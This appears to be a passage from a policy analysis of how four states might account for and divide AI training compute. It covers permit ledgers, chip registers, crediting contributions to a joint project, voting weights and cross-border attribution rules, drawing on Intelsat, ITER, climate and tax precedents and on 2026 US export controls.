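The states have to agree on who runs a central ledger, and A might refuse an organisation in which the other three could outvote it. National ledgers are easier to accept, but they still depend on the log. The UN planned to shut down Kyoto's log on 31 March 2026, and the UNFCCC warned that registries would generally be unable to transfer or cancel units afterwards without changes to their software. The four states would need to agree on who takes over if the operator stops.

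Each state keeps a full copy of a cryptographic ledger. A state signs its entries with a secret key, and each batch of entries includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without the others noticing. The states' computers have to agree before they add anything. Standard designs can tolerate f dishonest or broken members only if there are at least 3f + 1 members in all, so four states can tolerate one. If two of the four conspire, they can at least block new entries.

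The technology protects the history of the ledger, which was not what failed in 2011. A thief with B's key could still sell B's permits, and if B reported a 500-permit run as a 300-permit run, every state's copy would contain the false figure. The states could get most of the benefit by keeping ordinary national ledgers, signing each transfer and giving every government a copy of the shared log. With so few entries, officials could compare the copies by hand every month.

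### A register of chips

Several proposals would create an international register of AI chips and their owners. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 framework for verifying rules on large training runs relies on one, because without it inspectors can't tell whether a developer has declared all its chips.

Manufacturers would give every chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, perhaps using a secret key built into the chip, and report the identifier to the register. The buyer and seller would both confirm each sale. Cloud companies would report who rented their chips, and owners would report chips that broke or went missing. The register could stop tracking chips sold in small numbers to people who play video games or edit films.

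Owners need some reason to keep their entries accurate. One suggestion is a refundable deposit of about 5% of a chip's price, which the register would return over five years if random checks found the entry correct. That would be $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, or $225 million for B's 150,000 chips. B would notice that sum, but it probably wouldn't deter a government that had decided to hide a data centre.

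Comparing such a register of capacity with the permit ledger, which records use, would expose some false entries. For example, if D retired 3,000 permits for training at home, its 50,000 H100s could not have done the work in a year, so somebody else must have done it. The comparison is much less useful for catching a state that reports too little. A's 3,500 permits account for about 280,000 of its 700,000 H100s. The register would show that A owned the other 420,000, but not what A had used them for.

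## Crediting states for what they contribute to a common project

If the four states also built something together, such as a data centre that trained one model for all of them, their ledger would need to include each state's contributions as well as its permits. A contribution credit records what a state supplied and entitles it to something in return, usually time on the machines, votes, a share of the income, or a mix of these.

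A credit for contributing to the joint project should not also serve as a permit to train. If handing over chips also earned a state the right to train more, any state could loosen the limit for everyone by making a large contribution. The joint project would therefore have to use some of the 10,000 permits for its own training, and the credits would determine only who controlled the project and who benefited from it.

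### Putting chips, power and people into one unit

Suppose A brings chips, B money and engineers, C data, and D a site with cheap electricity. Money is the obvious common unit, but there are several ways to turn a contribution into money. Take 100 megawatts from a hydroelectric dam in D for one year, which comes to 876 million kilowatt-hours. With its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the dam could run some 71,000 of them, enough to use about 890 permits. The prices here are invented:

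| Method | Basis | D's credit for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The dam generates at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour | $18 million |
| Market price | Other buyers in D pay 8 cents | $70 million |
| Fixed agreed value | The states settled on 5 cents in advance | $44 million |
| Effect on the result | 71,000 chips, at $7,500 a year each, would otherwise stand idle | up to $530 million |

Valuing contributions at cost gives D less credit because its dam is cheap, and gives the most credit to the state with the least efficient power station. The market price is a fairer measure because it is what the project would have had to pay elsewhere. It works for electricity and ordinary chips, but national health records and permission to connect a huge data centre to the grid have no market price because nobody trades them.

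A fixed value lets everyone plan, and D keeps the gain if it can generate electricity more cheaply. But if the market price rises to 12 cents, D gives up 7 cents on every kilowatt-hour it delivers, so it may deliver less. Valuing contributions by their effect comes closest to measuring what matters to the project. But A can claim the same effect as D, because the electricity can't be used for training without chips, and crediting both in full would count the same computation twice.

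An engineer might earn $500,000 in A and $50,000 in D for the same work, so valuing staff at cost would give A ten times the credit. Using a common rate for each grade of job would avoid this. The land for a site is usually cheap, and the site is valuable because having permits and a grid connection ready saves time.

Data is the hardest contribution to value. If two states offer the same collection of web pages, the second copy adds nothing. Crediting data by the gigabyte would encourage states to submit large amounts of useless data. It would be better to train small models with and without each collection and compare their performance, though the results might not hold for a large model.

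Even contributions of money need to be recorded with their date, because the same sum is likely to buy a smaller share of a leading computing cluster in later years. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of hardware for the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. A billion dollars would pay for a third of that hardware in 2025 and about 5% in 2028.

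### What an old chip is worth

The easiest way to overpay a contributor is to credit its chips at the price it once paid for them. Suppose A hands over 10,000 H100s that it bought three years ago for $30,000 each, while B pays in $300 million. The project spends B's money on 10,000 new chips that cost the same but are 2.5 times as fast. If a chip lasts four years and loses value evenly,

value today = purchase price × (1 − age ÷ lifetime)

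and each of A's chips is now worth $7,500.

| How the project values the chips | A's credit | B's credit | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $300 million | $300 million | 50% |
| Value after depreciation | $75 million | $300 million | 20% |
| Work the chips can still do | 10,000 H100-years | 100,000 H100-years | 9% |

If contributions are valued at purchase price, state A gets half the votes for chips that will do a tenth as much work as state B's. A would also have a strong incentive to give the project its oldest equipment and keep the new chips.

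Depreciation accounts for wear but not for the arrival of faster chips, which is why A's share falls again in the last row. The depreciated value also depends on how long accountants assume servers last. Some large technology companies assume six years, which would make A's chips worth $150 million and A's share 33%. The market price of used H100s would reflect both age and competition from newer chips, although in a shortage old chips can sell for more than their book value.

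The project could instead credit chips each month for the work they do, based on their tested speed. A chip that broke would stop earning credit. State A would object if the project left its chips idle, so the fair basis is probably the hours they were available. A state's share would shrink unless it kept contributing, which is harsh on poor states. A rich state can replace its chips every few years, but a poor one may manage only a single large contribution and eventually lose its votes.

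### Satellites and fusion

Several international projects already keep accounts of this kind, though none of them was designed for training AI. They differ in what a contribution buys:

| Project | What earns credit | What the credit buys | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat (satellites) | Use of the system, matched by investment | Ownership, votes and financial returns | Every March, and when members joined or left |
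| ITER (fusion reactor) | Components and cash | A place in a project whose results all members share | At each completed milestone |
| EuroHPC (supercomputers) | Money and contributions in kind | Hours on a particular machine | Mostly settled when the states agree to build |
| LHC Computing Grid (particle physics) | Processors and storage | Nothing directly | Pledges yearly, work done monthly |

Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Under the permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, a member's investment share equalled its percentage of all use of the satellites. Officials measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months. A member that used more of the system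 therefore had to own more of it, which gave it more votes and a larger share of the returns.

When the shares changed each March, members settled the difference in cash. Accountants valued Intelsat at the original cost of its property minus depreciation and debts, so members received less credit for a satellite as it aged. If the value was $500 million and a member's share rose from 4% to 6%, the member owed $10 million, which went to those whose shares had fallen. Intelsat also paid members for the use of their capital, at a rate close to the world cost of borrowing plus an allowance for risk.

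Under the formula, a member whose share was due to rise could ask to keep its old share if others agreed to take up the difference, and no member could hold less than 0.05%. Members amended both provisions in 1996, and the text in Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002) includes those amendments.

Members had argued over the unit from the start. Before there were any satellites, they estimated future use from international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. New members could together take up to 17% of the total, reducing everyone else's share in proportion, and this supposedly left the United States with at least 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)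 A compute project that estimated future use from existing chips would favour A in the same way.

Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. But its members gradually built systems of their own, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over telephone calls between fixed points. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination forced it to match its competitors' prices everywhere, including in poor countries where it faced little competition. Its members privatised it in 2001.

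ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Europe bears 45.46% of the construction and the other six members 9.09% each, according to ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The six supply about nine-tenths of their share as components and the rest in cash, according to the organization's website. Members agreed in advance on the value of each component in ITER Units of Account, a currency created for the project, with one unit worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. Any member that makes a given magnet receives the same number of units, whatever the magnet costs to make. In its fact sheet *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, Fusion for Energy, the agency that delivers Europe's share, gives independence from exchange rates as the advantage of contributing components.

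A European Commission paper lists the values, the percentages and the assignment of components to members as separate agreed documents. That separation is worth copying because it lets a state argue for making a particular component for the sake of its industry without renegotiating its share of the cost.

A member receives credit when ITER's staff validate a milestone. The director-general updates the value of the unit of credit each year for European inflation, which raised it from €1,975 in 2023 to €2,082 in 2024. ITER Organization also adjusts credits annually for changes to contracts and to the design, so even the fixed values can change. China's total fell from 181,208 units to 174,913 during 2023 because accountants reversed more of its previously estimated credit than it earned from new milestones.

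All ITER members share the project's scientific results, so a state that bears 9% of the cost can use all of them. ITER Organization's *2017 ITER Financial Report* describes this to members as "a highly leveraged investment".

The weakness of fixed prices is that they don't prevent delays. The European Parliament's *ITER* (2017) reports that the project's cost estimate had been raised and its completion date pushed back several times, with first operation then expected in 2025. Under the current plan, research will start in 2034. Repairs to parts of the reactor vessel and its thermal shield delayed one stage of assembly by nearly two years. Each member pays for its own cost overruns, which don't appear in the common accounts, but a late component delays the project for every member.

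Fixed values suit a magnet that a country makes once. Chips lose value every year, so the four states would need to agree in advance on a schedule of declining values, for example 100 units for a new chip of a given speed, 70 a year later and 45 the year after. They would still have to guess how quickly better chips would arrive.

### Machine time and pledges

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers jointly with European governments. Its credits are the closest to compute rights. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) has separate articles on the use of the machines, the Union's access time and commercial use. The basic principle is that the Union gets hours in proportion to its share of a machine's total cost, including operation, and the states that contributed to the machine divide the remaining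 hours according to their contributions. For LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that cost about €200 million, the Union paid roughly half, Finland paid about a quarter, and other countries in the consortium paid the rest.

The arrangement is simple because each machine has its own accounts and a fixed amount of time to divide. It is harder to decide whose contribution a given sum is. According to Parltrack, a website that follows European legislation, members of the European Parliament wanted money from programmes that the Union co-finances, such as its regional development fund, to count as the contribution of the state that spent it. A state could then earn hours with money that had partly come from other member states. The Parliament also wanted the Union to cover up to half the cost of mid-range machines, where the Commission had proposed 35%. Since hours are allocated according to funding,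 a higher Union share would also leave the host with fewer hours.

The owner of a share of the hours still loses out when the machine arrives late or ages. LUMI was due in 2021, but users had to wait until around the end of 2022 for its main processors. A tenth of a machine's time is also worth much less in its fifth year than in its first. Governments next wanted "AI gigafactories", which are much larger data centres for training AI. In 2025 the Commission concluded that the rules could not fully support these and proposed amendments.

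The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links more than 150 computing centres in around 40 countries to process data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Each year funding agencies pledge processing power and disk and tape storage, and a review board compares the pledges with what the experiments need. Monitoring software then records the work each centre does, multiplying processor time by the processor's score on a standard benchmark so that an hour on a fast machine counts for more than an hour on a slow one.

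A country does not get back the computing hours it contributes. The experiments run their jobs wherever there is capacity, and physicists can analyse the same data however much their country pledged. Agencies are expected to contribute roughly in proportion to how many of their scientists take part, but the agreement is not legally binding, so the main consequence of a shortfall is embarrassment. This works among physicists who depend on one another for decades, but it would be a weak basis for a project whose members might be military rivals.

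The grid's main accounting problem was its benchmark, which was based on software from 2006. Its scores gradually stopped matching how fast newer processors ran the physicists' own programs. In 2023 the grid adopted a new benchmark made from those programs and scaled it so that centres did not have to retest old machines. A compute project would have the same problem if it measured contributions in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed. Training speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so a benchmark based on real training runs would credit contributors more accurately.

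### Three proposals for an AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in which votes are proportional to equity. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

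Members may contribute money or "in-kind services or products", but the plan has no rule for valuing the in-kind contributions. The founders' percentages are set in advance and they invest in proportion, so valuation would mainly determine how much cash each still owed, as at ITER. It would matter more for the 23%, where a generous valuation would give a contributor a larger stake.

The plan is less clear about votes than about equity. Companies may buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than the two-thirds that major decisions require. If the 10% for non-members carried no votes either, the American share would be 78%. The plan's summary includes a second safeguard, the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits it. Negotiators would need to restore that safeguard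 or state that the American vote stays at 52% whoever buys the other shares. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models without depending on the United States or China. Members could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or talent "in calibrated amounts", with access and licensing rights scaled to match. They do not say who would set these amounts, how to compare engineers with chips, or whether contributions would buy votes. They say the founders should choose whether members license the models, use them through a central body or release them to everyone.

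CERN's "proportional contribution model" has been cited as a precedent for crediting states for their contributions, but paying more to CERN doesn't earn a country extra votes or privileged access. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. Middle powers would have to choose between this model, which would give a poor member full access, and one that treats contributions as investments, which would not.

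*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model in which almost no one would need to negotiate the value of a state's contribution. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals around the world would buy their shares. A state with chips or electricity could sell them to the company and buy shares with the cash. The market would set both prices, which is an advantage over having a committee decide what a contribution such as a dam is worth.

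Equal investments would not buy equal influence, however. Bostrom imagines, as an illustration, classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. Investors whose 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of all shares would outvote the holders of the other 99%, with one vote each, by about ten to one. Each country's holding might also be capped, for example at 20% of the shares.

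Shares in Bostrom's company carry no right to compute or to use the models. He acknowledges that the host government might restrict the sale of advanced AI abroad, so D could own part of the company and collect dividends but still have no access to its AI. He answers that investors would at least have a stake and some say, which they would lack under a purely American project.

### What each member adds

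Forethought's eight smaller founders would hold less than 2% each on average, although several make things that every AI project needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The price of one machine greatly understates what a project would lose without it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result according to what each member adds.

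Suppose X brings chips, Y brings power and a site, and Z brings staff. No member produces anything alone. X and Y together produce 60, because they can hire less experienced staff. X and Z produce 20 on rented power, Y and Z produce nothing without chips, and all three produce 100. Imagine the members joining one at a time, with each credited for the increase it causes:

| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
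|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Y, X, Z | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Y, Z, X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

The last to join gets credit for everything that was waiting for it, so any single order would be unfair. Averaging over all the orders removes the advantage. In general, member i receives

φ_i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

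where S runs over every group without i, s is the number of members in that group, n is the number of members in all, and v is what a group can produce. The fraction is the chance that exactly that group has joined before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four reasonable conditions. The shares add up to the whole result, two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share, and a member who adds nothing gets nothing. If the members run two projects, each member's share in the combined project is the sum of its shares in the two. The rule solves the problem of the dam because chips and power both get credit for being necessary, without the same result being counted twice. Its shares can differ sharply from those based on cost. If X had spent $80 million and Y and Z $10 million each, dividing by cost would give X 80% instead of 46.7%.

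Negotiators would struggle to use this method because they can observe only what all three members produce together, which is 100. The other numbers are claims about projects that nobody built. Z could argue that it and X would produce 40 together, not 20, because power is easy to rent. If the others accepted this, Z's share would rise from 16.7 to 20 and X's from 46.7 to 50, while Y's would fall from 36.7 to 30. X and Z would want to exaggerate what they could produce together, and Y could not run an experiment to refute them. A project with seven members, like ITER, would have 127 possible groups to argue about.

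The shares also depend on who counts as a member. Suppose the power company and the landowner in Y count separately, and the project needs both of them to avoid renting power. Each then gets 25, so Y's side receives 50 instead of 36.7 for the same contribution, while X falls to 35 and Z to 15. States would therefore have a reason to split up on paper, as they would under equal quotas.

Shapley values are therefore more useful as a check than as a formula for a treaty. If the states negotiated a share of only 5% for Y, the calculation would suggest that Y had been badly treated under almost any plausible assumptions, but they could not use it to determine whether 33% or 37% was right.

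### Should larger contributors have more votes?

The argument for contribution-weighted votes is mostly practical. A state is unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of chips to a project that others control, and states that pay have a reason to watch for waste. Forethought's account of Intelsat gives some support, since early American control helped the members agree within two years of the law that began it.

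But weighted votes can give smaller contributors less power than their share of the votes. If A, B, C and D hold 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the votes, and a simple majority decides, A decides everything. B has no more power than D, despite contributing three times as much. The same is true whenever one member has more than half the votes, as in Forethought's division, where the largest share is 52%.

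A more serious objection is that the project's decisions affect people who could not afford to contribute. A state's contribution reflects its wealth, and its returns help pay for the next contribution, so an early lead in votes can grow. The largest investor may also lose the most money from a pause, which makes it a poor judge of when to pause. Bostrom concedes that people in low-income countries would each have very little influence in his model, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. That is a fair question if the alternative is an American national project, but a treaty among states could give them more influence than either.

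One remedy is to give each state some basic votes, as the International Monetary Fund does with a little over 5% of its total. If the four states divide 20% of the votes equally and 80% by contribution, A has 61%, B 17%, C 13% and D 9%. A still wins alone under a simple majority. But if important decisions require two-thirds, A needs one partner, and any of the other three has enough votes. Without the basic votes, A's 70% would pass the two-thirds mark alone.

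The states could also cap A's votes. Intelsat's permanent agreement limited the United States to 40% however much it used the system. If A kept 40% and the other three divided its remaining 30 points equally, they would hold 25%, 20% and 15%. A could then win with any one of them, and the three together could outvote A. But A might stop contributing once it reached the cap, because further chips would bring no more votes. The project would have to offer A something else for additional chips, such as income or machine time.

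That is a reason to separate votes from compute time. The states could divide some of the machine's hours by contribution, as EuroHPC does, and decide when to release a model by a ballot with one vote per state. A would receive compute time in return for its chips without also gaining control over decisions that concerned everyone. However, a single large training run cannot be divided. If the project set aside 1,000 permits and split them by contribution, D would get 50, a tenth of what a run of the largest size needs. For the joint model, it is more useful to share access once the model is finished, and each state could receive a basic amount of access before any was divided by contribution. A's government would still ask why it should provide most of the chips but have only one of the four votes on when anybody may use the model.

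## Deciding whose compute it is when it crosses borders

The four states have so far trained models only on chips at home. But a firm from A might build a data centre in B, fill it with its own chips and rent them to a developer in D. A single site can involve even more parties. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, on Mondaq (2025), lists separate companies for owning the building, guarding it, owning the chips, securing the software and using the compute. An attribution rule decides which state's account the ledger keeper charges for the compute used.

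Suppose a developer in D trains one model with 600 permits' worth of compute. It rents chips abroad because D's own 50,000 H100s are busy. Half the work happens in A, 30% in B and 20% in C, and a firm from A owns all the rented chips. Spread over a year, the run would occupy about 24,000 H100s in A, 14,400 in B and 9,600 in C.

The host rule charges the state where the chips stand, the owner rule charges the state where their owner is based, and the developer rule charges the state of the organisation that trains the model. A split rule gives each of these connections a weight:

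charge to state i = F × (h × host share + o × owner share + d × developer share)

F is the size of the run in permits, and the weights h, o and d add up to one. With equal weights, A surrenders 100 permits for hosting half the chips and 200 as the owner's home state.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 300 | 180 | 120 | 0 | 600 |
| Owner | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
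| Split, equal weights | 300 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 600 |

If permits trade freely, the choice of rule matters less than it appears to in the table. Under the host rule, A, B and C could refuse to rent out chips until D's developer handed over 600 permits, and D has plenty to spare. The permits would then come from D under either the host or the developer rule. But the choice still determines which government has to keep the records and answer for a shortfall, and it matters a great deal if D has not joined the agreement.

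### The records behind each rule

A government applying the host rule needs to know how many chips are on its territory and how much training they did. It can send its own inspectors to find out. Some governments are starting to collect the basic figures. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

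The host rule encourages firms to build wherever permits are plentiful. D, which ended the year with 2,585 unused permits in the earlier example, might welcome the data centres these would attract. The rule does harm when a firm builds in a state outside the agreement, because the members' recorded total falls although the training continues, a problem climate economists call leakage.

The owner rule requires a register of chips that also names the companies behind the registered owners. Otherwise, a firm could reduce the compute counted against its home state by placing chips in a subsidiary elsewhere. Companies already separate ownership from use for ordinary financial reasons. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the AI company xAI was arranging for a separate company, financed by outside investors, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to it. If those investors came from four countries,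 somebody would have to decide which country's budget the compute counted against.

Sales figures are a poor substitute for a register. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher interviewed by the Hindustan Times, notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 despite having no major AI lab, and treats this as a rough sign of how much compute in the region serves foreign developers. But Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer, according to its annual report for fiscal year 2025, which puts shipments to Singapore at under 2% of the total. Using invoices to divide up compute would have counted chips against Singapore's share that mostly went elsewhere.

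The developer rule needs the most information. Officials have to know who rented the chips, who controls that company, whether it was training or serving customers, and what it did at every other site. Most of this information is in the private records of companies in other states. A developer might also have a foreign affiliate do the training, or buy a finished model. It can even move to another country, as Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, did when it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A treaty would have to fix the developer's nationality as of a particular date, preferably before the run begins.

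A split rule needs all three sets of records, but it reduces the gain from each kind of manoeuvre. If the firm from A moved its chips into a company registered outside the agreement, A would need 600 fewer permits under the owner rule but only 200 fewer under the equal split. The weights would be hard to negotiate, because A would prefer to put all the weight on the developer, B and C would be happy with the owner or the developer, and D would accept anything except the developer.

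### How 600 permits become zero, or 1,200

If the agreement lets each state choose its own rule, a training run may not be charged to any state. Suppose A adopts the developer rule and records nothing, because the developer is in D. B and C adopt the owner rule, which assigns the run to A, and D adopts the host rule, which assigns it to the other three. Each government can defend its choice, but 600 permits' worth of training appears in no state's account.

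The run is overcounted instead if it trains a model for the common project and earns contribution credits. As hosts, A, B and C claim 600 permits' worth of credit between them. A claims another 600 because its firm owns the chips. Together they claim 1,200 credits for 600 permits' worth of work, and D may also want credit because it paid the rent.

These mistakes don't cancel out, because every state gains from a smaller charge and a larger credit, and so will tend to undercount the compute it uses and overcount what it contributes unless one rule binds everyone. Corresponding adjustments between buyer and seller would not solve this by themselves, since the two sides must first agree whose compute it was.

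If every run had a number, the ledger's double-entry check would catch both errors, because the charges under that number would have to add up to 600, and so would the credits. The states would still have to divide the credit for the 600 between the hosts and the owner, perhaps according to the market prices of the power and the chips. The check also works only if somebody registers the run.

### Fuel that belongs to no country

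Climate negotiators faced the same question over the fuel that ships and aircraft burn on international journeys. A ship may take on fuel in Singapore, fly Liberia's flag, belong to a Greek company and carry Chinese goods to Germany. In 1996, officials under the UN climate convention drew up eight options for assigning the emissions. One would assign them to the country that sold the fuel, much like the host rule. Others, which resemble the owner and developer rules, would assign them to the country where the ship or aircraft was registered, the country where its operator was based, or the country of the passenger or cargo owner.

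Governments could not agree on any of the proposed ways to assign emissions from international flights and shipping to individual countries. Countries report emissions from the fuel they sell for these journeys separately and leave them out of their national totals. The Kyoto Protocol asked industrialised countries to deal with these emissions through the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

Each of the obvious rules for assigning shipping emissions to countries would have burdened a few of them disproportionately. One rule would have charged the country where the fuel was sold. Singapore sold about 55 million tonnes of ship fuel in 2024, and burning it releases about 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly three times Singapore's own emissions. Charging the country of registration would have made Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands responsible for more than two-fifths of the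 world's shipping capacity, until owners registered their ships elsewhere. A small state that hosts enormous data centres for foreigners would have the same objection to a rule that charges compute to the host country.

Emissions from international aviation and shipping roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019 and came to more than 3% of the world's carbon dioxide. No government had to fit these emissions within its national target. That gap doesn't explain all of the growth, because trade and tourism would have pushed emissions up under most rules. In 2016, the aviation agency agreed a scheme under which airlines offset part of the growth in their emissions. In October 2025, members of the shipping agency postponed for a year a vote on charging for emissions.

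The European Union eventually acted alone. Since 2024 it has charged ships for all their emissions on voyages between its own ports and for half on voyages to or from other countries. If the government at the other end charges for the remaining half, the whole voyage is covered once. A compute treaty could likewise count half of any run that involves a non-member, though the other half would go uncounted until the non-member's government counted it.

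### Charging the producer or the consumer

For ordinary goods, climate treaties use production accounts. China's total includes the emissions from a steel plant in China even if all the steel goes to France, so this is the host rule applied to carbon. Economists also calculate consumption accounts:

consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

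The difference can be large. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that rich countries' net imports of emissions from developing countries grew from 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. That was more than the cuts the rich countries had promised at Kyoto. Some governments publish consumption accounts as statistics, but no climate treaty uses them to set limits.

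Production accounts survived partly because governments control the factories on their territory and already have the data. For a consumption account, statisticians have to use models of world trade to trace steel from the furnace, through a car factory in one country, to a buyer in another. Supporters of consumption accounts answer that, under production accounts, a country can meet its target by closing its steelworks and importing steel.

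Compute should be easier to trace than carbon, because each rental has a contract, a customer and a log of the work. In the 600-permit run, production accounting assigns 300 permits to A and none to D. Consumption accounting assigns none to A, which exported all 300, and 600 to D. Applied strictly, though, consumption accounting would assign the compute to the places where the model is used. Half of its users might live in B, and if the developer published the weights, people everywhere could use the model and train it further. It makes more sense to assign the compute to the developer's state, because the developer decides how large the run will be.

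Since January 2026, companies importing steel, cement and several other goods into the EU have owed a charge for the emissions from making them, but they can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. D could likewise deduct any permits that a host state had already retired for the same run. This would avoid counting the same run twice while some states still used the host rule.

### Dividing a company's profits

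Governments have much more experience with split rules in taxation. When a company operates in several American states, each state taxes a share of its profit. For much of the twentieth century, most states used roughly the same formula:

state's share = ⅓ × share of property + ⅓ × share of payroll + ⅓ × share of sales

But no state had to adopt it, and Iowa counted only sales. The Moorman Manufacturing Company, which made animal feed in Illinois and sold some of it in Iowa, complained that the two states were taxing part of the same profit. In 1978 the US Supreme Court sided with Iowa, ruling that the Constitution did not require states to use the same formula.

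Most states have since moved to counting only sales. A weight on property or payroll works like a tax on building a factory or hiring people, while a weight on sales falls on companies wherever they produce. In 2000, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Edward Maydew estimated that cutting the payroll weight from a third to a quarter raised a state's manufacturing employment by about 1.1%, largely at the expense of other states. In 2016, Kimberly Clausing examined later data and found little sign that the formulas affected where companies hired or invested. Even if she is right, state governments acted as though they did. With compute, a weight on hosting would discourage data centres, and governments competing for them would press to reduce it.

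Different formulas can also leave some profit untaxed. If a state's formula counts only sales, and a company ships goods from there to a state where it owes no tax, neither state taxes the profit. Accountants call this "nowhere income". Some states have a "throwback" rule, which assigns such sales to the state of origin. A compute treaty could similarly require the hosts to retire permits for a run if the developer's state does not.

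Canada's provinces avoid most of the trouble by using the same formula to divide a company's profit, based half on payroll and half on sales, so each dollar is normally counted once. The European Commission proposed a common formula for companies in the European Union in 2011, but the member states, which must agree unanimously on tax, never adopted it. Canada had a federal government to coordinate the provinces. The four states, like the European Union's members, would have to agree among themselves, which would probably be easier before anyone knew which large runs the rule would apply to.

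### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, American export law mostly depended on where the chips went. A Chinese company could not buy the best ones, but it could apparently rent them in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changes this.

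Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit to 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country, and WilmerHale finds no exception for American operators.

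This is essentially a developer rule, and the Bureau defines the customer broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that the rule also covers customers from elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company, take part in such training or provide models to such a company. Exporters must obtain the data centre's checks on whether anyone in the covered countries has "direct or indirect ownership or control" of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

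The Bureau also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. Katten advises operators to track the compute allocated to each group of related customers across such sites. A national quota would require much the same record.

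The threshold measures capacity instead of compute used, so it would not work as a permit account. A customer that rented 700 H100s all year would stay below it but could use nearly nine permits, while one that rented 8,000 for a week would be far above it but use about two. Because systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, the count also depends on what the chips do, as it would under a training budget.

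Elsewhere the same document uses different connections, combining a host rule with an exemption by owner. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of where the chips will be located, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. The exporter must then file monthly reports, which contain nearly all the information a chip register would need. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

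By contrast, the new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The same developer using the same number of chips could therefore be covered in Norway but not in Texas. That may make sense for an export law, but a shared budget could not exempt the member with the most chips.

The Bureau now says another test, in an older control, has applied since 2023. It covers exports "for an entity" in China, including cases where that entity remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Before the new rule, Nvidia had reportedly told data centre clients to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, those customers could still use 49,000. An attribution rule that charged only the majority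 user would also encourage users to stay just under half, so each user should be charged for its own share.

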